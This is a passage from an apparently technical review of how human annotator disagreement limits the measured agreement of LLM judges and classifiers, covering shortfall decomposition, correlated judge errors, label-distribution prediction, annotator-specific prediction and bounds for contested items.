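Xu and colleagues dropped the claim that the short description was better. In their earlier check on 168 images, the judge agreed with individual annotators slightly more than the annotators agreed with each other, and they found no sign of this bias. But the check had only 21 images for each type of text, too few to detect a bias smaller than about 0.45 points.

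## When a model falls short for reasons other than human disagreement

The agreement limit is the best result any model could achieve, and an actual model can fall well below it. When a model matches people's contested labels poorly, human disagreement may explain most of the poor result or almost none of it. In each of three 2026 studies, the correlation between a model's ratings and a panel's average was only roughly 0.3, but the reasons were very different.

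### Dividing a shortfall

Suppose a model correlates at $r$ with the panel's average, and a perfect predictor would correlate at $L$. The model's distance from a perfect correlation then has two parts:

$$1 - r = (1 - L) + (L - r)$$

The first part comes from noise in the human ratings and the second from the model. The table applies this split to Parkinson and colleagues' street-safety model and to two studies of LLM judges. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people rate chatbot replies. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had three law students rate how comprehensively GPT-5.4 had analysed human rights cases. The limits are Spearman–Brown estimates based on the agreement within each panel.

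| | Model's correlation | Limit | Lost to human disagreement | Lost to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, chatbot replies | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Caption model, street safety | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.5, legal analyses | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

More ratings per item would help a lot in the legal study, but only a better judge would help in the study of chatbot replies.

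The last column makes models look better on noisy labels, because noise also reduces the measured effect of a model's mistakes. A model that correlates at 0.7 with the shared values falls short of the limit by 0.30 if the human ratings are perfect, but by only 0.14 if the limit is 0.48. Spearman's correction avoids this problem and gives 0.28, 0.36 and 0.69 here.

For category labels, the part of the error that is due to the model rather than to human disagreement is usually a range. If people agree on 68% of yes-or-no items, the best a model can do at matching one annotator is between 68% and 80%. If a model matches 60%, between 8 and 20 of the 40 missing points are therefore due to the model. As long as the annotators are interchangeable, any shortfall below human–human agreement is due to the model.

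The division becomes unreliable when people barely agree. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares LLM judges with workers' ratings, averaged by occupation. Random halves of the raters correlated at 0.049, which implies a limit of about 0.30. But the paper's interval for that correlation runs from 0.010 to 0.087, so the limit could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.40. A judge that correlated at 0.15 could be at the limit or less than halfway to it. *Measured or Real?* (2026) also warns that Spearman's correction fails when the estimated reliability is near zero.

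*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) makes a similar division for individual items. Its method separates real disagreement among experts, which more labels can't reduce, from the judge's own uncertainty, which they can. Lail tested it on Nie and colleagues' sentence pairs, which have 100 labels each. Sending experts the items with the highest estimates of the judge's own uncertainty removed 83% more error than sending those with the most total uncertainty. However, choosing the items with the fewest labels worked equally well.

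### High human agreement and low model agreement

Tiwari's annotators scored 300 replies from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores of two annotators correlated at 0.967 on average, and no pair fell below 0.939. Llama 3 8B correlated with the annotators' average score at only 0.275, and Qwen2.5 7B at 0.340.

Random variation in the judges' scores can't explain this either. Each judge scored every reply three times, and Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of replies and Qwen did for 92.3%, so averaging more runs would change almost nothing. Llama also scored replies 23 points too high on average. Its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with people's on factual questions but 0.03 on mathematics, where Qwen's correlation was 0.51, so part of the problem is probably weak ability in particular subjects.

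Both judges are small and old by 2026 standards, so these results are weak evidence about current frontier models. Human agreement is also surprisingly high for a task that included judging writing, perhaps because GPT-2's replies were so uneven that the good ones stood out. If the annotators had influenced each other, the real limit would be lower than 1.00, but it would have to be far lower to explain a correlation of 0.275.

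In *Hotter and Colder* (Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson, 2025), GPT-4o mini and volunteers labelled Icelandic blog comments. On two emotions, the volunteers agreed well with each other, but the model did much worse.

| | Human–human alpha | Comments with at least two human labels | Model's kappa with the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.86 | 32 | 0.53 |
| Surprise | 0.75 | 23 | 0.35 |

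The alphas are imprecise because there are so few comments. If "yes" and "no" were about equally common, an alpha of 0.75 on 23 comments would mean roughly three disagreements. Two more would lower it to about 0.57, which is still well above the model's 0.35.

The model may have labelled surprise much more narrowly than the volunteers did. It gave only 27 of about 800,000 comments the highest rating. For sympathy, the volunteers may have used the narrower definition, because the Icelandic word *samúð* tends to suggest condolences after a death. The paper's text describes sympathy as another case of high human agreement, with an alpha of 0.83, but its table gives 0.53. The model's kappa was about 0.25, so it fell short either way, but the size of the gap is unclear.

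### Models that agree with each other but not with people

In the legal study, alpha for comprehensiveness was 0.09 among the three law students and 0.41 among three LLM judges. The judges' correlations with the students' average were 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent with a pattern that models share rather than with human judgement.

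Their data support a milder conclusion, that all three judges did at least as well as another law student would have. With an alpha of 0.09, a fourth student should correlate with the average of the other three at only about 0.14. Even if alpha understates the students' agreement and any two of them really correlated at 0.20, a fourth would reach only about 0.29.

Raina and colleagues call the low human alpha an artefact, because most ratings were near the top of the scale and 87% were within one point of each other. The same explanation applies to the judges' low correlations with those ratings. The judges' own scores varied more, which gave them more to agree on. When GPT-5.4 had no guidance on the steps of the analysis, the judges were more likely than the students to decide that it had left one out, and a missing step scored zero.

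*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that models can share a standard that people don't. It compares five LLM judges with three human raters on three qualities of 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Task quality measured whether an answer met requirements that raters could check. The paper treats the other two qualities, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, as subjective.

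| | Two people | Judge and one person | Judge as a share of human–human | Two judges | Two judges, if they shared only people's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% | 0.530 | about 0.37 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% | 0.356 | about 0.12 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% | 0.349 | about 0.16 |

The first four columns all compare individuals, so averaging doesn't favour the judges. On all three qualities, the judges agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. Human disagreement can't explain that, because the limits it sets, between 0.60 and 0.69, are the square roots of the first column and so are higher than the agreement between people.

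Agreement between people doesn't limit how well models can agree with each other, because models can respond to different things than people do. Two model judges that scored answers purely by length would agree perfectly, however much people disagreed. If two judges each correlate at $c$ with the value that people share and have nothing else in common, they correlate with each other at $c^2$. Any correlation above that comes from something else the judges share, such as similar training data.

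The last column of the table estimates $c^2$ by squaring the correlation between a judge and a person, then dividing by the correlation between two people. People's shared judgement could account for about 70% of the correlation between judges on task quality, but only a third on linguistic acceptability. For the legal judges, a similar calculation gives about 0.25 of their 0.41 agreement. Much of that agreement may therefore reflect something the students also recognised.

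### Why more judges may not help

Averaging several model judges reduces their individual errors but not the errors they share. Mukherjee and colleagues compared averages of up to five judges with a held-out human rater. On task quality, two judges were enough to match the held-out rater. On linguistic acceptability, even the average of five judges correlated with the other two human raters at only about 0.38, while the held-out rater correlated with them at 0.43.

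The paper extrapolates that no number of similar judges would match a person on either subjective quality. This is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that the gains from averaging shrink faster than they normally do. Under the standard formula for averages, about eight to ten judges would match a person on hallucinations, while linguistic acceptability is too close to call. Even with unlimited judges, though, the correlation would level off between about 0.4 and 0.5, below the limit of 0.73 set by human disagreement.

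Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors on 1,000 of the sentence pairs with 100 human labels each. With that many labels, the limit for matching the majority is probably above 90%. The vote of nine LLM judges matched it on 72.0% of pairs, barely more than the best single judge. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\phi$, then $k$ judges are worth roughly this many independent ones:

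$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}$$

The judges' errors were correlated ($\phi$ = 0.39), so nine judges provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, including any where their wrong labels differed, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Even when unanimous, the judges matched the human majority only 90.9% of the time.

Stronger models may share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as judges on pairs of answers where the preferred one was known. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, compared with about 0.2 for ten runs of smaller open models. Some of these shared errors could be mistakes in the reference labels, since accurate judges would all appear wrong on the same mislabelled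 pairs.

A shared bias can also push every judge in the same direction. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four LLM judges assessed whether 50 medical answers were appropriately uncertain. When GPT-5.5 disagreed with the stricter of two clinicians, it was more lenient 16 times and stricter once. The other three judges also leaned towards leniency, so a vote among them would do little to correct the bias.

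### Whether models apply the written rule better than people

Nakamura and colleagues argue that a model that disagrees with a person isn't necessarily wrong. Models could agree with each other because they follow the codebook, and disagree with people because people drift from it. Agreement between models can't confirm this explanation, because models that misread the codebook in the same way would also agree with each other and disagree with people. Repeatability can't confirm it either, as Tiwari's judges show.

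A model that follows the written rule should give the same labels when researchers change something the rule doesn't mention. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, tested this with GPT-4.1, which judged whether later papers had answered a research question. When Mao reran the same prompt, the new labels matched the originals with a kappa of 0.91 to 0.95. When Mao replaced the labels' names with neutral codes and left the definitions unchanged, kappa fell to 0.57. GPT-4.1 had evidently relied partly on what the names suggested.

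Researchers can also use items for which the rule gives only one answer. Mao gave the judge papers retrieved for a different question, so the label should almost always have been "not addressed". The judge still labeled them as engaging with the question 20% of the time, compared with 74% for papers retrieved for that question. People didn't take this test, so it doesn't show that they would have followed the rule any better. On the ordinary items, two human annotators had a kappa of only 0.17. Five models had kappas of 0.17 to 0.26 with the professional annotators, while two frontier models had a kappa of 0.60 with each other.

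Following a rule also takes ability, which the two small models that did worse with Nakamura and colleagues' longer codebook may have lacked.

Another approach is to ask an expert to choose between human and model labels without knowing which is which. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, did this with messages that teachers had sent to an AI assistant. Three people and five models labeled the messages using a codebook of 72 labels, and each message could have several. On average, two people's sets of labels overlapped by 52%, while a model's and a person's overlapped by only 30%. Yet the expert preferred the human labels in 51.5% of decided comparisons and the model's in 48.5%.

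The average combines labels with very different results. When only a model or only a person had applied the label for English-language skills, the expert approved of 61% of the models' labels and 30% of the people's. For teaching materials at several levels of difficulty, the expert approved of 27% of the models' labels and 86% of the people's. Results also varied by model. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to people in 59% of comparisons, which could be due to chance, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37%.

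This test nearly settles the question, but it used only one expert, who may have preferred a different reading of the codebook rather than a more faithful one. The three people had also discussed borderline cases and written down their decisions before labelling. If the models' instructions left out some of those decisions, the models lacked information that the people used. In the simulation by Richie and colleagues, missing information of this kind lowered model–human agreement. A fairer test would give the people and the models the same written rules and ask several experts to cite the rule behind each choice.

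Researchers can also check how labels change when people resolve their disagreements. If people had just applied the rule carelessly, their corrected labels should move towards the models' labels. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how chatbots behave when users push back, resolving disagreements raised alpha among the human annotators from 0.46 to 0.79. For labels of whether a chatbot had warned the user, kappa between the author and another person rose from 0.26 to 0.80. *Conduct Under Pressure* interprets this as a sign that people's labels had moved towards another person's rather than the models'.

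## Targets that item-level disagreement does not limit in the same way

The limits derived so far apply to models that give one answer per item. Some researchers instead want to know how opinion divides, what a particular person would say, or how often a chatbot flatters its users overall, and disagreement affects each of these targets differently. For example, no single label can match more than six in ten people on the reply about the elegant paragraph, but a model that predicts "60% honest, 40% sycophantic" can be exactly right about how opinion divides.

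### Predicting the whole distribution

Suppose a model gives label $y$ a probability of $q_y$, while a share $p_y$ of people choose it. The usual score is the cross-entropy:

$$-\sum_y p_y \log_2 q_y$$

Each person's label adds a penalty, which is larger if the model gave that label a low probability. Cross-entropy is the average penalty, so lower is better.

The minimum is the entropy of the human answers, and a model reaches it by predicting $q = p$. This follows from the fact that $\ln x$ is never larger than $x - 1$:

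$$\sum_y p_y \ln\frac{q_y}{p_y} \le \sum_y p_y\left(\frac{q_y}{p_y} - 1\right) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The table scores four predictions for the reply about the elegant paragraph, whose entropy is 0.97 bits.

| Predicted split, honest/sycophantic | Top label matches a random person | Cross-entropy | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 60% | 0.97 | 0 |
| 75/25 | 60% | 1.05 | 0.08 |
| 90/10 | 60% | 1.42 | 0.45 |
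| 99/1 | 60% | 2.67 | 1.70 |

All four predictions favour "honest", so they get the same percent agreement. Inoshita treats cross-entropy as a separate way of scoring emotion classifiers, with its own limit. That limit is the entropy of the human labels, and any excess over it is due to the model, although having only a few labels per item makes the entropy look too low.

Some researchers prefer the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between the predicted and observed shares and is zero for a perfect match. With a small panel, the observed shares are noisy. If five people label the 60/40 reply, even the true distribution will be 0.33 away from their labels on average, and no prediction can do better. With 100 people, the figure falls to about 0.08. Disagreement still limits the score, but collecting more labels shrinks the limit toward zero, which isn't true when the target is one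 person's label.

Small panels can also make the Manhattan distance favour the wrong prediction. If opinion splits 90/10 and five people label the item, predicting 100/0 gives an average distance of 0.20, while the correct prediction gives 0.24. Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, but it becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to a label that an annotator chose.

### How close current models come

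Learning With Disagreements is a competition in which teams predict how annotators disagree. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of its third edition, which drew submissions from 15 teams. Teams could predict the label distribution for each item, each annotator's label, or both. The baseline always predicted the most common distribution or label in the training data.

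| Task | Annotators | Distance from distribution, best team | Distance from distribution, baseline | Error on individual labels, best team | Error on individual labels, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Sarcasm, 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Paraphrase, −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Whether one text implies another | 4 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

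The distances aren't comparable between tasks, because the organisers used different measures for ratings and categories. The best team's irony score of 0.422 may be closer to the limit than it looks, because only about five people labelled each exchange. With panels of that size, even the true distribution would score 0.26 on an item that splits people 80/20 and 0.33 on one that splits them 60/40. The results for the last two tasks may make the systems look better than they are, because the leading ones also used the annotators' written explanations, which would partly reveal the labels if they covered the test items.

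LLMs not trained on a dataset's labels tend to match the distribution of those labels less closely than models that were. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four LLMs label 2,000 GoEmotions comments 40 times each, and treated the share of runs that gave each emotion as the model's prediction. They compared these shares with the annotators' using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no label in common. The LLMs' average divergences ranged from 0.45 to 0.59. RoBERTa, a small model trained on GoEmotions, averaged 0.30, though this comparison favours it if its training data included any of the 2,000 comments.

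None of these models could have reached a divergence of zero with only three to five annotators per comment. If four emotions are equally popular and three people each choose one, even a model that predicts the exact distribution has an expected divergence of about 0.27 from their labels. But this sampling noise can't explain why the LLMs' divergence was 0.31 to 0.56 on comments where all the annotators chose the same emotion, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. The LLMs were also poor at predicting which comments divide people. The entropy of their answers had a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.24 with the entropy of the annotators' labels, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa.

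Running a model many times may be a poor way to get a label distribution. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared repeated runs with asking the model what proportion of annotators would say yes, using data on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. On items that divided people, the model's stated proportion was closer to the human proportion than the result of repeated runs in 98% of 120 matched comparisons. Repeated runs were usually better at predicting the majority label.

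Ni and colleagues also tested models that had learned to reason by practising on problems with a single correct answer. These models beat ordinary chat models built on the same base in only 18% of comparisons on items that divided people, though they came slightly closer than the chat models to the human proportions on randomly chosen items. The models tested date from early 2025 or earlier, so the result may not apply to current ones.

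Pooling many models is also a poor substitute for asking a few people. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, collected one label per item from each of 32 LLMs on three language-inference tasks, including the sentence pairs that Nie and colleagues had labelled 100 times each. They then calculated how many people's labels would give an equally good estimate of the human distribution. If two people agree on a share $A$ of items, the labels of $m$ random people have an expected squared error of

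$$\frac{1-A}{m}$$

Setting this equal to the error of the 32 models and solving for $m$ gives 2.3 to 3.75 people, depending on the task. By the paper's extrapolation, even an unlimited number of similar models would do no better than about four people, because the models share errors. Each model gave only one label per item, so asking the models for proportions instead might have worked better.

A model that already classifies well may need only a small correction to match the distribution of annotators' labels. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, trained models to grade the severity of cyberbullying on Instagram. Five people labelled each comment, and all five chose the same severity for only 4.1% of the 9,553 comments in the main analysis. Models with similar accuracy against the majority label could differ greatly in how well they matched the distribution.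 Adjusting a model's probabilities after training achieved most of the improvement that came from retraining it on the distributions, and this also held for datasets on abuse and irony. This is plausible because models trained on majority labels are often overconfident. In the table for the elegant paragraph, changing a 90/10 prediction to 75/25 removes more than four fifths of the excess cross-entropy.

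### Labels from a particular group or person

A model may do better if it knows who is labelling. Suppose annotators come from several groups, with a share $w_g$ in group $g$, and $p_{y|g}$ is the share of that group who would choose label $y$. A model that knows the group can give each one its own most popular answer, so its limit is at least as high as that of a model that doesn't:

$$\sum_g w_g \max_y p_{y|g} \ge \max_y \sum_g w_g\, p_{y|g}$$

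The two sides are equal if every group has the same most popular answer. The table shows three ways two equally large groups might respond to the reply about the elegant paragraph.

| Group A, "honest" | Group B, "honest" | Limit, group unknown | Limit, group known | Lowest cross-entropy, group unknown | Lowest cross-entropy, group known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 70% | 70% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
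| 80% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

In the first row, the groups differ by 20 points, but "honest" is the best guess for both, so knowing the group doesn't help a model match single labels. It does help the model predict the distribution of labels, where any difference between the groups is useful.

Labels can depend substantially on which group of annotators gives them. In the preference data that Jha reanalysed, crowd workers and experts gave different answers on 23.6% of the comparisons where each group was unanimous. A model that gives one answer per comparison can match only one group when they differ, so it can match at most 88.2% of these labels. This limit does not apply to a model that takes the group as an input.

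Knowing an annotator's demographic group is often less useful for predicting their labels than knowing who the annotator is. Inoshita and colleagues cite a 2023 warning by Orlikowski and colleagues that differences between individual annotators can't be reduced to group demographics. If most disagreement is within groups, knowing an annotator's age or gender will barely change the best guess of their label. Even when the annotator is known, how consistently that person labels limits how well a model can predict their labels.

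In the 2025 competition, the best predictions of individual labels relied on the same annotators' earlier labels. The winning team gave an LLM as many of these as possible for each annotator, which led to large gains on all four datasets, while adding demographics made almost no difference. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, came second with a similar method that used ten examples per annotator. The three best teams all predicted individual labels first and then added them up to get the distribution. Demographics, especially nationality and ethnicity, were more useful to a team with a smaller model.

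Irony was the hardest case. The best team got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for the baseline, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators may explain this. That can't be the whole explanation, since the sarcasm data had even more annotators, who each gave about 37 ratings compared with about 190 for irony, and the best team still reduced the error on sarcasm by a third. All the annotators in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't measure how well these methods would work for new annotators.

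Bisharat and colleagues used irony labels from men and women to test models that aren't given the annotator's group. A model that predicted the overall distribution matched both groups better than one trained on majority labels, but the performance gap between the groups did not shrink. They point out that a shared model gives one distribution per comment, so it can't reflect a difference between men's and women's answers to the same comment. But a performance gap can also occur when the model doesn't favour one group's views. If women disagreed more among themselves than men did, even a separate, perfect model for each group would match individual women less often.

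An annotator's background may also appear to matter because people with different backgrounds did different tasks. In Nakamura and colleagues' crowd-worker experiment, workers with more education or more interest in the news agreed with the researchers' labels about five to six percentage points more often. Among workers who did the same task, the differences fell to two or three points and were no longer significant. With 165 workers spread over 15 tasks, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

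### Averages over many items

Someone comparing two chatbots may not need to know which replies were sycophantic, only how many. Random labelling errors matter less for this purpose. If every label has a probability $f$ of being flipped, a true rate of $r$ gives an expected measured rate of

$$f + (1-2f)\,r$$

With 20% of labels flipped, true rates of 30% and 50% appear as 38% and 50%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, but the order stays the same. Two annotators who made such errors independently would agree on only 68% of the replies, yet with enough replies their labels would still rank the chatbots correctly. If the researchers know the flip rate $f$, they can solve for the true rates.

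Detecting the smaller gap with the same confidence takes about three times as many replies. For a fixed number of labels, labelling more replies is better than collecting more labels per reply. With 3,000 labels per chatbot, labelling 3,000 replies once gives an expected gap of 12 points, or 9.4 standard errors. Taking a majority vote of three on 1,000 replies widens the expected gap to 15.8 points, but this is only 7.3 standard errors. The advice is the opposite for predicting a consensus label, because a larger panel raises the limit on how well a model can do.

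The order may change if the judge's errors depend on which chatbot wrote the reply. Suppose a judge detects all of the first chatbot's sycophancy but only half of the second's, because the second flatters more subtly. The measured rates are then 30% and 25%, and the worse chatbot looks better. Adding more replies only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. The image judge described earlier had this kind of bias, since it favoured images made from a short description far more than people did.

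### Twenty-five models rated by people and judges

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) measured how much averaging helps in practice. Twenty-five models answered 20 prompts five times each, giving 2,500 responses. A panel of three LLM judges rated all the responses on five traits, such as wordiness, and 151 people rated 300 of them. On single responses, the correlation between human and LLM ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference, the tendency to follow instructions and withhold judgement, to 0.60 for guardedness, or caution.

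Averaging the ratings for each model raised these to 0.38 and 0.78. The first column of numbers in the table uses the intraclass correlation, a stricter measure that also counts differences in level as disagreement.

| Trait | Single responses, intraclass correlation | Averaged by model, same 300 responses | Averaged by model, judges' ratings of all 2,500 | Limit for the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
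| Guardedness | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Responsiveness | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Boldness | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Verbosity | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Deference | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

The benefit is clearest for boldness. The judges could barely tell which individual responses were bold, but they ranked the models by boldness much as people did. The correlations on the 300 shared responses are probably somewhat inflated, because Contreras chose those responses partly to cover the full range of the judges' scores. The averaged figures are also imprecise because there are only 25 models. The 95% interval for the 0.63 figure runs from 0.18 to 0.84.

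Each limit in the last column is the square root of the reliability of the human averages. The limits are well below 1 because the typical model had only 37 human ratings. By the Spearman–Brown formula, four times as many ratings would raise the limit from 0.79 to about 0.93 for guardedness and from 0.56 to about 0.80 for deference. The judges were already close to the limit on verbosity but less than halfway to it on deference.

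Contreras also reports an apparent bias that remains after averaging, but noise in the human ratings may explain most of it. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words a model wrote, while people's correlated at only 0.44. The human averages for verbosity were very noisy, and Spearman's correction for that noise raises 0.44 to about 0.79, so people may judge verbosity by length almost as much as the judges do.

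Another result is harder to attribute to noise. The models' ratings of their own responsiveness (how well they adapt to and engage with users) correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Correcting for noise raises the correlation with people's ratings only to 0.26. The judges' ratings and the models' self-descriptions may both reflect an idea of a good assistant that people don't share, although Contreras considers the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

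### Bounds for contested items

The correction for random flips assumes that every item has a right answer that annotators sometimes miss. For texts without one, Nakamura and colleagues recommend the range described earlier. Let $A_i$ be 1 if text $i$ is contested and 0 otherwise, and let $Y_i$ be the label of a text that is not contested, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The share of positive texts, $\theta$, is then between two extremes:

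$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-A_i)Y_i \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[(1-A_i)Y_i + A_i\big]$$

The lower bound counts every contested text as negative, and the upper bound counts every one as positive. In the earlier example, with 30% clear positives and 20% contested texts, the bounds are 30% and 50%. The width of the range equals the share of contested texts, so adding more texts of the same kind won't narrow it, but a clearer codebook might.

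A researcher who had annotators guess on the contested texts would probably get about 40%, with a small margin of error if there were many texts. Nakamura and colleagues object that such an average depends on how much weight each reading gets. The 40% is still a good estimate of something else, the share of all labels that would be positive if people split evenly on the contested texts.

Reading every text to decide which are contested may be impractical. Nakamura and colleagues recommend having people review a random sample, using disagreement between LLMs as a rough guess for the rest, and correcting that guess with the sample. For example, if the models disagree on 25% of all texts, but reviewers find that this overstates the contested share by five percentage points, the corrected share is 20%. Reviewers should count doubtful cases as contested, because missing contested texts makes the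 range too narrow, while including too many only makes it wider than necessary.

The same approach works for regressions. Nakamura and colleagues revisited a study of which countries describe climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. They reviewed 200 passages from speeches and judged 24 to be contested (12%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points). Seven LLMs labelled all 4,525 passages. Conventional methods gave fairly precise estimates of the differences between groups of countries, but the contested passages were enough to reverse the sign of an estimated coefficient.

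These bounds can be too wide for comparisons, because they let contested items count one way for one group and the opposite way for another. Suppose 30% of one chatbot's replies are clearly sycophantic and 20% are contested, while for a second chatbot the figures are 45% and 15%. The ranges, 30–50% and 45–60%, overlap, so the first chatbot could be up to five points worse. But if all the contested replies were treated the same way, the second chatbot would be worse, by 15 points if none counted as sycophantic and by 10 points if all did. Researchers still need the wider bounds if the two chatbots' replies are contested for different reasons, since a clearer codebook might then settle them in opposite directions.
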